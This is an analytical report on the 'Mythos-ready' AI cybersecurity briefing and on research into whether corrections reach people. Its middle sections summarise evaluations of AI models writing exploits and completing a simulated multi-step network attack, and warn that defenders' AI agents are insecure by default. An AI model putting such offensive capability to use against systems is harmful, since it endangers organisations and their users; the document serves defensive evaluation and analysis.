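The briefing's risk register lists 13 risks, five rated critical, seven high and one medium. *Mythos-ready Security Program*, a page on the personal wiki ai-era.pages.dev, sets out the register and the actions in version 1.0.

The first critical risk is that AI lets attackers write exploits much faster. Patches add to this risk because an attacker can ask an AI model to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out which flaw the patch removed. People did this by hand long before Mythos, and a security company may have found Log4Shell that way. If AI makes the comparison quick and easy, everyone who delays installing a patch is in more danger from the moment it is released.

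Another critical risk comes from defenders' own AI agents. These agents often have wide access to a company's systems, and the briefing describes them as insecure by default. The only risk rated medium is that security teams hear so many warnings and sales claims about AI that they ignore all of them.

Each of the 11 actions has a starting time and a period for completing it:

| Action | When to start | Time allowed |
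|---|---|---|
| Have AI agents review the company's own code | This week | Ongoing |
| Require security staff to use AI agents | This week | Ongoing |
| Prepare for continuous patching | This week | 45 days |
| Protect the AI agents | This month | 45 days |
| List all software and shut down what nobody needs | This month | 90 days |
| Harden the network and its logins | This month | 6 months |
| Set up a permanent team to find and fix flaws | Within 6 months | 12 months |

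The advice to harden the network depends least on Mythos. It includes dividing a network into parts, so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the others, and requiring logins that a fake website cannot steal. It also includes egress filtering, which stops a company's machines from making unexpected connections to the outside and, according to the briefing, "blocked every public log4j exploit".

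That is plausible for the main attack, in which Log4j had to download code from the attacker's server. But an attacker could also put a password into the name of the server Log4j was told to contact, and looking up that name could leak the password even if a filter blocked the connection. Egress filtering would have been good advice in December 2021, but "every" is probably too strong.

The last action in the table, called VulnOps, is to create a team that continuously looks for unknown flaws in all the software a company uses, including software it bought, and fixes them largely automatically. The briefing tells companies to plan from the start for triage, which is deciding which reported flaws to deal with first.

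### Actions that conflict

Version 1.0 acknowledges that some recommendations contradict each other if a company follows them literally. It tells companies to patch faster, but also to wait through a cooling-off period before installing updates. Attackers sometimes hide malicious code in an update to a popular component, and waiting a few days gives others time to notice it. The delay also leaves any flaw that the update fixes open for longer.

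The briefing gives no general rule and leaves readers to use their judgement. A company could reasonably install updates at once when they fix flaws that attackers are using, and let routine updates wait. That works only if the company can tell which kind of update it has, and risk 1 implies that attackers may learn this from the patch before its users do.

The timetable creates a second conflict. It calls for companies to require their security staff to use AI agents this week, but to start protecting those agents this month and take up to 45 days to do so. The text, however, calls for mandatory controls from the start and for limits on agents before companies use them near live systems. A reader who copied only the table into a project plan would have agents working before the protections were complete.

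The briefing also puts the patching work in an awkward order. It gives companies 45 days to prepare for a flood of patches but 90 days to find out what software they have, which was the most helpful thing to know during Log4Shell. It recommends software bills of materials for this, although they performed poorly then.

The authors say the timetable is aggressive and may not suit every organisation. Version 1.0 refers organisations that cannot afford adequate security to industry groups and national response teams. That helps them find support, but it doesn't give small firms a shorter list of what to do first.

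### From the draft to version 1.0

ai-era.pages.dev's *The “AI Vulnerability Storm”* summarises version 1.0, last updated on 1 May. Set beside the draft, it shows more additions than corrections:

| Subject | Draft of 12 April | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Time attackers took to exploit a flaw in 2026 | "Hours", "less than a day" and "minutes", in different places | About 9 hours |
| Firefox | 181 exploits in Anthropic's test | Adds 271 flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, found with Mythos |
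| Restricted access at other AI companies | "Other AI model vendors" have similar programmes | Names OpenAI's Trusted Access programme |
| Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system | Bug reports rose from 2 to 10 a week, all now real | Adds that developers are removing code to leave attackers fewer targets |

Version 1.0 kept the 72% exploit success rate, the timescale for open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), and the remark that using a coding agent is now easier than using Excel. It still marks the risk register and the actions as drafts.

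At least two of the draft's supporting details had problems. It reports that programs in a US government competition found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours, without mentioning that the organisers had planted them. Its link for the claim that the software project curl had stopped paying for bug reports is dated January 2024, when curl was still paying. Version 1.0 repeats the competition result, and the wiki's summary of it doesn't mention the planting either.

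Version 1.0 still gives 12 April as its original release date, so readers cannot tell from that date alone which version they have. On 30 April the City of San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2026) attached the 12 April draft to a memo about police cameras that read licence plates, although a later version was available. The board cited the draft's warning that a flood of exploits was weeks to months away. The board's own security recommendations, such as strong logins and prompt patches, would have been the same with either version.

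In the attached copy, a reader notes that two neighbouring paragraphs say nearly the same thing. The reader also objects to the phrase "Mythos-ready", because other leading models and smaller ones would probably have similar results within a few months to a year. The title stayed in version 1.0, but by August the Cloud Security Alliance had renamed the project, as its *Frontier Ready Cybersecurity* shows.

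In July, some of the same people, including Evron and Easterly, also published further advice in *After Mythos* (Andress, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). A company still working from the April briefing would have found this advice only if it noticed a document with a different title and publisher.

### Did attackers really speed up from years to hours?

The briefing's most quoted statistic comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website that Epp, head of security at Sysdig, launched in March 2026. The site measures the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, using 3,533 pairs of CVEs and exploits from CISA's list of exploited flaws and two databases kept by the security company VulnCheck.

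The right-hand column below gives the longest delay the data could have contained at the end of March 2026 for a flaw disclosed on January 1 of each year.

| Year | Average time to exploit | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 years | 8.2 years |
| 2019 | 1.9 years | 7.2 years |
| 2020 | 1.3 years | 6.2 years |
| 2021 | 10.8 months | 5.2 years |
| 2022 | 9.7 months | 4.2 years |
| 2023 | 4.9 months | 3.2 years |
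| 2024 | 56 days | 2.2 years |
| 2025 | 23.2 days | 15 months |
| 2026 | 9 hours | 3 months |

Brian Martin, who has long worked on vulnerability databases, criticised the Clock in March 2026. He said its definitions shifted, some of its dates were wrong and its data for the early years were uneven.

"Exploit" can refer to an attack that uses a flaw or to the publication of code that could be used in one. CISA's list records flaws that attackers have used. One of VulnCheck's databases collects exploit code, which a researcher may publish without anyone ever attacking with it. If the mix of the two changes from year to year, an average that combines them can change even if attackers behave as before.

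Wrong dates and uneven data could distort the figures for the early years most. CISA began its list in November 2021, so it added older flaws retroactively. If attackers first used a flaw in the week of its disclosure in 2018 but a database recorded the date CISA listed it, the flaw would appear to have gone unexploited for about three years. Such errors would make exploitation in 2018 look slower than it was and exaggerate the later fall in the time to exploitation.

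The Clock also understates the average time from disclosure to exploitation for recent years, even if every date is right. A flaw disclosed in 2018 and first exploited in 2021 counts towards the 2018 average, but a flaw disclosed in February 2026 that attackers will first exploit in 2029 cannot be in the data yet. Suppose that every year attackers exploit half of the flaws within a day and the other half after two years. The average for an old year is about one year. Three months into a new year, only the quick half has appeared, so the average is at most one day, even though attackers have not changed.

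The size of the last drop fits this explanation. The average fell by a factor of about 60 between 2025 and 2026, and it had never before fallen by more than a factor of three in a year. A fairer comparison would count, for every year, only the attacks that came within three months of disclosure. The 2026 average of nine hours is still far below the three-month maximum, so most of the flaws in that year's data must have had an exploit almost immediately. Attackers may have become faster, or the flaws that reach these databases first may be the kind that are exploited quickly.

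The average also covers only the minority of flaws that somebody exploited or wrote an exploit for. A company that treats "nine hours" as the deadline for installing each new patch would therefore rush many unimportant patches.

Quick attacks were not new either. Heartbleed and Log4Shell had already given defenders good reason to treat a serious flaw in popular software as an emergency, whichever average the Clock shows.

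The number became less precise as people repeated it. The draft's chart caption gave less than a day, but a later page said that time to exploitation had fallen to minutes. CXO Insight ME, a Middle Eastern technology publication, gave 2.3 years as the figure for 2019, but the later version gives it for 2018. Joyce (2026), in *Getting "Mythos Ready" with your Defenses*, wrote that the time from discovery to weaponisation had fallen from weeks to hours, but the Clock starts at disclosure, which can come months after discovery. Version 1.0 still included the statistic more than a month after Martin's criticism.

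### Where the 72% came from

The draft's timeline reports that Mythos found thousands of zero-days in every major operating system and browser, then gives a "72% exploit success rate". A reader would naturally conclude that the model could exploit 72% of those flaws. Automox, which sells patching software, joined the two facts in one sentence in its post *What Mythos-Ready Means for Your Patch and Remediation Strategy*.

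The 72.4% rate comes from Anthropic's Firefox test, where Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits in 181 of 250 attempts. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice, or 0.8% of the time.

In each attempt, Anthropic gave the model known crashes in an older version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. The model had to turn a crash into a working exploit, so the test did not measure whether it could find the flaw. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a successful attack on one page from reaching the rest of the computer. Almost all the successful attempts used the same two flaws.

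Because both models faced the same task, the comparison with Opus 4.6 is still good evidence that Mythos was much better at writing this kind of exploit. But the 72% figure is a poor forecast of how often an attacker would succeed against an ordinary company, since a real attacker would have to find a flaw first and then get past the sandbox.

### How outsiders checked a model they could not use

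The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Mythos Preview directly. The model succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. Anthropic's 72% came from different tasks, so the similarity is a coincidence.

The Institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the Institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. This test was the best independent support for Anthropic's claims, but it showed a smaller lead over the previous model than the 181 exploits to two that Anthropic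 had reported.

AISLE, a company that uses AI to find software flaws, tested whether Mythos's skill at this was unique. It showed small, cheap models, including open-weight ones, only the relevant code for flaws from Anthropic's announcement. All eight models it tested recognised Anthropic's leading example, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD.

This weakens the idea that only Mythos could understand such flaws, but choosing the right piece of code is a large part of the work. A model searching an entire operating system has to examine thousands of pieces and raise few false alarms. AISLE argued that a good system built around the model can do that selection, and its record supported this. By February 2026 it had found 12 unknown flaws in OpenSSL, the library at the centre of Heartbleed. AISLE also sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. The draft briefing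 already linked to the AISLE test.

VulnCheck counted the public CVE records that credited Anthropic and found dozens, whereas Anthropic had announced thousands of flaws. An early count was bound to be low, because Anthropic had said that more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and publishing them would have helped attackers.

The CVE count can be misleading even after patches are released. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox and rated 180 of them as high severity, but only three CVEs credited the work. Mozilla often groups many flaws found by its own team under one CVE, so the wiki's summary that three of the flaws "warranted" CVEs wrongly suggests that the other 268 were trivial. Abhay's KB's *Mozilla Says 271 Vulnerabilities Found by Mythos Have 'Almost No False Positives'* (2026) summarises a news report in which Mozilla described almost all the findings as real.

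The count of three CVEs depends more on how Mozilla records bugs than on what Mythos found. The Cloud Security Alliance uses the same numbers better, citing the ratio of about 90 findings per CVE as a sign that companies can no longer judge their workload by counting CVEs.

### Was the alarm justified?

The trade publication SecurityWeek was the most alarmed, predicting that criminals, governments and bored teenagers would all eventually obtain Mythos and that current defences "will not cope". It said the briefing helped with preparation but was not a solution. Joyce, one of the briefing's contributing authors, called it one of the most important cybersecurity documents of the year.

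Critics such as Martin and AISLE mostly disputed the specific claims that exploitation had sped up as much as the Clock showed and that Mythos was far ahead of everything else. A company could accept both criticisms and still expect a difficult year. If small models can already recognise serious flaws, as AISLE found, then attackers may already have this ability, and restricting access to Mythos protects defenders less than the limited release suggests.

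The disagreement is largely about whether attackers had been short of flaws to exploit. If they were, a model that finds thousands of new ones changes a great deal. But many attackers already had enough, because so many organisations leave old flaws such as Log4Shell unpatched. An attacker who can get in through one of these has little use for a zero-day.

Mythos is a new danger for well-defended organisations, which have usually removed the old flaws, and it adds to the danger that other organisations already face. The briefing's advice to patch known flaws and divide up networks helps both groups, and it would have been worth following even if every claim about Mythos had been exaggerated.

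### How the advice looks at the end of 2026

The briefing's most testable forecast was about open-weight models, whose makers cannot withdraw them or block dangerous requests once people have downloaded them. According to the draft, if similar abilities appeared in open-weight models within six months to a year, the benefit of early access would end. Automox later repeated this forecast without the "if".

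Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months on cybersecurity. If that lag is counted from 7 April, the public would have a model as capable as Mythos Preview between early October and early November 2026, at the early end of the briefing's range. The estimate describes the usual gap on tests, so open-weight models could take somewhat longer to match Mythos in real attacks.

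The forecast that other closed models would catch up within months was, if anything, too cautious. By the end of April, the UK AI Security Institute had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack.

Under the timetable, a company that began in mid-April could finish the 45-day and 90-day tasks by July, well before open-weight models were likely to catch up. But the timetable allowed 12 months to set up a permanent team for finding and fixing flaws, so even a company that started at once would finish that task about half a year after those models were likely to catch up.

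Evidence on the predicted flood of patches is mixed. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that scans of 12% of one company's systems produced more than 4,500 findings in six weeks, over 1,400 of them rated critical or high severity. If the rest of the company's systems were similar, a full scan would produce about 37,500. The Alliance does not name the company, and a finding is only a possible flaw that somebody still has to check. The figure still supports the briefing's advice to plan for triage from the start, since no ordinary team could check that many findings one by one.

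Organisations that only install other people's software may face fewer updates than the number of flaws suggests. Mozilla's developers had to fix 271 flaws, but a Firefox user receives many fixes in a single update. The draft warned companies to expect a deluge of patches from about 40 vendors with early access. It would have been more useful if it had distinguished the number of flaws developers must fix from the number of updates companies must install.

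The advice to start by asking an AI agent to review any piece of code was sound but optimistic. Mozilla credited its low number of false alarms to combining Mythos with its own software, which guided the model through Firefox's code. A company that simply asks a weaker public model for a review should expect more mistakes. According to the draft itself, early AI-written bug reports to the Linux kernel described flaws that did not exist.

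The forecast that attacks would become more frequent is the hardest to judge. The Cloud Security Alliance quotes Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a vulnerability, more than with any other method. The figure in the previous year's report was 20%. Verizon's reports normally cover incidents up to the preceding October, so this rise came before Mythos. It supports the briefing's statement that the trend was already under way, but doesn't show what happened after April.

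One entry in the risk register was out of date within months. It warned boards that the EU's AI Act would bring new requirements for audits, incident reports and cybersecurity in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The entry was reasonable at the time, but a company that relied on it could have spent money in 2026 preparing for duties more than a year away.

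## Do corrections reach the people who acted on the first version?

As far as anyone has measured, corrections reach only a minority of the people who relied on the wrong version. Correcting advice means finding the error, publishing a better version, and getting that version to the people who used the first one. Correction lag covers the first two steps, and correction reach measures the last.

Publishers of free advice rarely know who followed it. The best measurements of whether corrections reach people therefore come from places that keep a public record of who repeated what, such as social media posts, citations in scientific papers and a website where programmers answer each other's questions. People there often find errors quickly, and delivering the correction is usually the weakest step. On the social network X, many corrections fail before delivery because too few other users approve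 them.

### Three rumours after the Boston Marathon bombing

Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, collected about 10.6 million tweets from the six days after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. They chose three rumours that proved false and counted the tweets that repeated each one and the tweets that corrected it.

| Rumour | Tweets repeating it | Tweets correcting it | Ratio |
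|---|---|---|---|
| An eight-year-old girl died while running the race | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| US forces or a private security firm carried out the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| Sunil Tripathi, a missing student, was one of the bombers | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

Corrections of the first rumour, the story about the girl, peaked in roughly the same hour as the story itself, but far fewer people passed them on, and the story kept circulating after the corrections had faded. Many of those who corrected the second rumour criticised the speculation among themselves and did not talk to the people who believed it.

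The third rumour ended differently. In the early hours of 19 April, false tweets about Tripathi jumped from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690. Corrections were already starting to outnumber them when the FBI named the real suspects shortly before 6:40 that morning, and the rumour died out within a few hours. The FBI's announcement, which people had been waiting for, probably did more to stop the rumour than thousands of individual replies.

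These ratios measure tweets rather than readers, and one correction from a popular account may reach more people than a hundred others. Twitter also limited how many tweets the researchers could collect at busy times. Starbird and colleagues note that an earlier study of the 2010 earthquake in Chile found about one correction for every false tweet, so the Boston figures are not a general rule. However, Security Magazine's *During Disasters, Active Twitter Users Likely to Spread Falsehoods* describes a similar pattern in a study of four rumours, two from Boston and two from Hurricane Sandy. Between 86% and 91% of active users spread the false claim, and nearly as many did nothing to correct it.

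### How late Community Notes arrive

X, formerly Twitter, has since built a formal correction system called Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes about misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, followed 237,677 posts that had received at least one proposed note. When X displayed a note, it typically appeared 18.1 hours after the post. Most of the sharing was over by then, since half of the reposts an average post got in its first 36 hours came within 6.25 hours.

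*Beyond the Crowd* (2025), an analysis of 30,000 notes on health posts, found a median delay of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and a further 7.2 hours before the raters reached a verdict. Almost 88% of the notes never got enough votes for a verdict. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that other users often correct a post in replies before a note does. Readers have to scroll down to find those replies.

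More recent figures still show long delays. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, analysed 1.8 million notes and found that published notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. Only 11.5% of notes reached agreement on publication. Fortune (2025) reported another group's average of 14 days in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022. The two averages probably differ so much because they cover different sets of notes and because a few very late notes can raise any average. The median is a better guide to the typical wait.

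Writing notes faster has not solved the problem, because they still have to wait for raters. The R Street Institute (2026), an American think tank, found that notes written by AI took a median of 6.0 hours to reach a verdict, compared with 6.3 hours for notes written by people. The AI notes did need fewer ratings for each successful correction, 304 compared with 908 for the human notes.

The system is under the most strain in emergencies. For *The trust consensus paradox*, ISD, a group that studies disinformation, examined popular false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Only 10% of the sampled claims got a visible note, and those notes were on average 46 hours late, which is too long a wait for someone deciding whether to leave home before a hurricane.

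### What a note does once people can see it

Notes work well on people who see them in time. Chuai and colleagues matched posts that had a displayed note with similar posts that did not, and compared how reposts changed in the two groups. Notes cut later reposts by 62% on average. The effect grew from 39% in the first hour to 68% in the twelfth, and was weaker for notes that appeared late.

But a note can only prevent future sharing. If a post has already had 80% of its reposts when the note appears, cutting the remaining 20% by 62% prevents only about 12% of the total. The people who shared the post earlier may never look at it again.

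A claim can also spread to a platform where its correction doesn't appear. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, took 340 false or misleading claims that had received helpful notes on X and searched for them among 12.8 million Bluesky posts. They found 140 of the claims there, in 916 posts. Nearly half of those posts appeared after the volunteers' correction was visible on X. Arora and colleagues warn that their sample is too small and covers too short a period to show how common this is in general.

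### Scientists go on citing retracted papers

A retraction is much more formal than a note, and scientists are trained to check their sources. By January 2022, journals and preprint servers had retracted 53 clinical studies of COVID-19. Other papers cited these studies 1,036 times, in 893 cases (86%) without mentioning the retraction or raising any doubt about the work.

Among the citing papers with a public submission date, 52% went to a journal before the retraction, so their authors could not have known about it when they submitted. The other 48% were submitted afterward, including one that cited a withdrawn study without comment 640 days after the withdrawal.

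The most notorious retraction, of the *Lancet* paper based on Surgisphere's data, also reached the most researchers. That paper accounted for 62 of the 143 citations that mentioned a problem. Without it, the share of citations with no warning rises from 86% to 91%. But according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hundreds of peer-reviewed papers have cited a retracted study on COVID-19*, researchers went on citing the other retracted paper in the Surgisphere affair, a *New England Journal of Medicine* study, long after its retraction, and more than a dozen studies reused its data in new analyses.

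The problem is older than the pandemic. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited a study after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

Retraction does have some effect, though. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with as many similar unretracted ones. Citations of the retracted papers fell from about five a year to two, while citations of the others rose from four to five. Many authors evidently learn of the retraction and stop citing the paper, leaving no trace that they were warned.

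Late notices may do much less. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) describes an analysis of 172 papers on clinical trials by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23, attached various warnings to 79 and done nothing about the other 70. Citations followed much the same pattern whether or not a paper had a notice. The notices came five years after publication on average, around when citations of such papers peak, and the team behind the analysis thinks the trials were by then too embedded in other work for the notices to affect citations. The team also believes the result applies widely, since the trials had appeared in 65 journals. Jodi Schneider, who studied citations across biomedicine with Hsiao, was not convinced that one researcher's papers are typical.

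### Obsolete answers on Stack Overflow

Programmers answer each other's questions on the website Stack Overflow, and many people copy code from the site into their own programs. For *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019), Zhang, Wang and colleagues searched comments for words such as "obsolete" and "outdated", then read 669 answers that really were out of date.

Of the 52,177 flagged answers in the full collection, 58% got the flagging comment within 24 hours of posting, so they were probably out of date from the start. Yet in the sample of 669, users had updated only 20.5% of the answers and added a new answer in 6.3% of cases. These responses took 118 days on average.

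Answers that cite internet standards allow a stricter test, because each standard has a number and a public list shows which ones are no longer current. Zhang and colleagues found 10,793 answers that mentioned a replaced standard, of which users had updated 611 (5.7%). Some of the others may not have needed a change, since an answer can mention an old standard for good reason.

Nearly 45% of the comments contained a better solution, so a careful reader could find it even if nobody had edited the old answer. But someone who copied the code last year has no reason to return and read the comments.

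### Why corrections get lost

Correcting a document does not correct the copies people already have. When Cloudflare revised its claim about Heartbleed, the e-mails it had already sent stayed the same. Scientific databases have a similar weakness. In a comment on Retraction Watch's article, a reader describes downloading the records of 47 papers that one journal had retracted. The retractions appeared only deep in the data, under "article type", and the reader's reference software gave no warning. The researchers behind the citation analysis added that two publishers had posted many of their warnings only on the articles' web pages, where indexing services did not pick them up.

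Earlier readers can also miss changes made without notice. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), 13,202 of the notes that X displayed, or 30.2%, later disappeared. A note can disappear if raters no longer agree that it helps after more of them have judged it. Someone who read the note and never went back would still believe it. Chuai and colleagues had earlier described displayed notes as fairly stable, so the rate may have risen or the two teams may have measured it differently.

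People also stop checking for updates when they think a job is done. An administrator who had changed the Log4j setting had no obvious reason to read Apache's page again four days later. Authors also stop maintaining their advice, and one Stack Overflow user objected, "I don't want to have to regularly rework my answers". The original authors pointed out only 24% of the problems in the flagged answers, while people who had not previously taken part in the discussion pointed out 38%.

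Finally, a correction is usually duller than the alarm. The Boston rumour with the worst ratio came with a photograph of a smiling child, while the correction could say only that she had not died. The three rumours also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that emotion made the difference. In *Correction of scientific literature* (2022), Besançon, Bik and colleagues argue that removing a paper can add to its mystique. They cite a discredited preprint on vitamin D that people were still quoting uncritically in November 2021, after the server had taken it down.

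### AI assistants and withdrawn findings

An AI assistant learns from text that may predate a correction, so it can repeat an error long after the author has withdrawn it. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three assistants with one question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. DeepSeek's low count is weak evidence that it checks for retractions, because an assistant that cannot find a paper will not use it, and ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question.

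ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but a newer test was no more encouraging. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* that no free AI tool could reliably detect or exclude retracted studies. OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, was reliable within medicine but fully accurate in only two of 13 cases.

Both tests used scientific papers, whose retractions are officially recorded where software could look them up. Practical advice often has no such record, so assistants may do worse with it. Neither team asked the assistants for instructions like the ones Apache withdrew.

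### Which practices raise reach?

The strongest evidence is on direct notice, and the results are mixed. E-mails to operators after Heartbleed clearly increased patching. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre ran a much larger trial with scientists, reported in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*. They randomly divided almost 16,000 retracted papers into two groups and sent 246,749 e-mails to people who had cited papers in the first group. After a year, new citations did not differ significantly between the groups.

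Of the 15,667 people who answered a survey question, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions before the e-mails. But the trial counted new citations by anyone, including people who had never received an e-mail, so a recipient might have stopped citing the paper without visibly changing the total.

A smaller trial, reported by Avenell, Bolland and colleagues in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, tested whether people alerted to an error corrected their own work. The team wrote to authors about 86 clinical guidelines and systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. All 86 relied on retracted trials, and the team judged that about half would probably reach different findings without those trials. Writing to three authors instead of one raised the share who replied from 40% to 62%, but did not lead to more corrections. A year later, journals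 had corrected only nine publications.

The difference from Heartbleed probably lies in the work required of recipients. An operator got a list of unsafe machines and could protect them with an update. An author had to redo an analysis and persuade a journal to publish the correction, and Besançon and colleagues report that many scientists give up on correcting their own papers because it is difficult. A notice therefore needs to come with a repair that the recipient can carry out and has a reason to want.

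X now automatically notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post once its note has been visible for 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). Notes typically take 18 hours to appear, so the total wait is about 42 hours. People who only read the post are not notified. In July 2026 Musk promised to send the notices as chat messages, which are harder to overlook.

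With a subscriber list, publishers know whom to notify about a correction, as Carnegie Mellon did with its update button during Log4Shell. But people who come for a single fix seldom sign up, and nobody seems to have measured whether subscribers act on corrections more often than other readers.

Version numbers and dated change logs help readers who come back to check, but they don't ensure that anyone updates old advice. Zhang and colleagues recommend that programmers state which version an answer applies to, and 27% of the comments pointing out obsolete answers cited a version number. But internet standards have always been numbered, and users still updated few of the answers that cited old ones. For scientific papers, Besançon and colleagues propose numbered versions with a record of what changed between them, but they have not tested whether this helps corrections reach more readers.

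An expiry date travels with every copy, so it can warn a reader who never hears of the correction. Arora and colleagues point out that Community Notes often describe the situation at one moment without stating when that description stops being true. But good advice would expire too. Almost 64% of the obsolete answers on Stack Overflow still worked for people with older software, and a date could have discouraged those people from using them. None of these studies tested expiry dates.

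Another approach is to attach the correction to copies of the post. Meta's *Community Notes* explains that a note on Facebook, Instagram or Threads also appears when someone reshares the post, and that contributors can agree to add it to nearly identical posts. Arora and colleagues built software that does this between X and Bluesky. It found 70% of the known matches, but more than a quarter of the posts it selected in a separate test did not fit the note. At that error rate, a person would need to check its choices, and raters are already in short supply.

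### Can too many corrections damage trust?

One objection to frequent corrections is that each visible reversal may make people trust later advice less. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) argues that trust in the notes may depend on their being rare. X shows a note only when people with different views agree on it, so showing more notes on divisive subjects would mean accepting less agreement. The argument is plausible but isn't based on an experiment.

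There is some evidence that corrections annoy people. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the research, reports that displaying a note increases anger in the replies by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0%. But people may be angry at the person who posted the false claim rather than distrustful of the correction.

Other studies suggest that people who post errors lose little when they are corrected. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) concludes that people do not unfollow an account because its posts have received notes. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares accounts before and after a correction and finds no significant change in how much they posted, regardless of how many times they had been corrected before. The first result is somewhat reassuring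 for honest advisers who make mistakes, but together the two suggest that careless advisers face few consequences.

These studies are about other people correcting an account, whereas the worry about guidance is that an agency will lose trust by reversing itself. People who receive corrections directly seem to mind less than one might expect. Of the 482 substantive e-mails that DeVito and colleagues received in reply, 58% were positive about the project, and most of the operators who answered the Heartbleed e-mails were grateful. But both results cover only people who wrote back, so they would miss anyone who lost confidence without replying.

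Corrections can also reach too many people. *Corrective Information Does Not Necessarily Curb Social Disruption* (2021) models how a rumour and the tweets correcting it affected sales of a product. People who never saw the rumour learn from the correction that others may be acting on it, which can give them a reason to rush to the shops too. The paper proposes that only people who saw the rumour should pass on the correction.

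Getting a correction to the people who acted on the first version is hard on a social network but easier for an organisation that knows its readers. The organisation can write to those people and interrupt them only when they need to do something differently, much as Carnegie Mellon did during Log4Shell.

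## When is it better to publish advice before it has been checked?

It is better to publish unchecked advice if people can undo a wrong step and nearly all of them will hear about the correction. If many people will miss the correction, it is usually worth taking a few days to check the advice first.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a publisher must choose how many days, t, to spend checking advice before releasing it. The numbers below are invented to show how the considerations fit together, so they cannot be used to decide a real case.

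Each day without advice causes a loss of D. The first draft has a probability p₀ of being wrong, which falls to p₀·e^(−t/τ) after t days of checking, so about 37% of the original risk remains after τ (tau) days. Correct advice ends the losses. Wrong advice leaves people unprotected and does extra harm, H, for instance because they believe they are safe, so the daily loss becomes D + H. Losses end after c days (the correction lag) for the share of people who receive the correction, 1 − m (the correction reach). The remaining share, m, never receives it, and their losses continue for T days.

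The average cost of publishing something wrong is:

K = (D + H) × ((1 − m)·c + m·T)

The expected loss from publishing on day t is:

D·t + p₀·e^(−t/τ)·K

Another day of checking always costs D. It also lowers the expected cost of an error, but by less each day. The best time to publish is when the two are equal:

t* = τ × ln(p₀·K ÷ (τ·D))

If the result is negative, the publisher should release the advice at once.

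With D = H = 1, p₀ = 0.4, τ = 3, c = 4 and T = 60, K is 2 × (0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 60) = 10.24 if 2% of followers miss the correction. The best time to publish is then 3 × ln(0.4 × 10.24 ÷ 3), or about 0.9 days. If 20% miss the correction, K is 30.4 and the best time is about 4.2 days. In the table, one unit of loss is the loss from one day without advice.

| Share who miss the correction (m) | Best day to publish | Expected loss on that day | Expected loss if published at once |
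|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2% | 0.9 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 7.2 | 12.2 |
| 86% | 7.9 | 10.9 | 41.7 |

Publishers can therefore justify releasing advice earlier when their corrections reach more of the people who followed it. Publishing at once does hardly more harm than publishing at the best time if corrections reach 98% of those people, but about 70% more if they reach 80%. A university that can e-mail everyone who followed its advice could reasonably release a draft that a news site should hold back.

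In this example, the best time to publish depends more on how many people see the correction than on how quickly it comes. If 20% miss the correction, cutting the lag from four days to one moves the best time only from 4.2 days to 3.7. Halving the share who miss it moves the best time to 2.8 days.

A worse emergency justifies publishing sooner when D grows and H does not. If both become ten times as large, the best time to publish stays the same, because mistakes become more harmful along with delay. Slower testing also makes a longer delay worthwhile. If checking and correction take ten times as long, and uncorrected errors last ten times as long, the best delay rises from 4.2 days to 42. This is one reason to wait longer before publishing advice about a drug than advice about a software setting.

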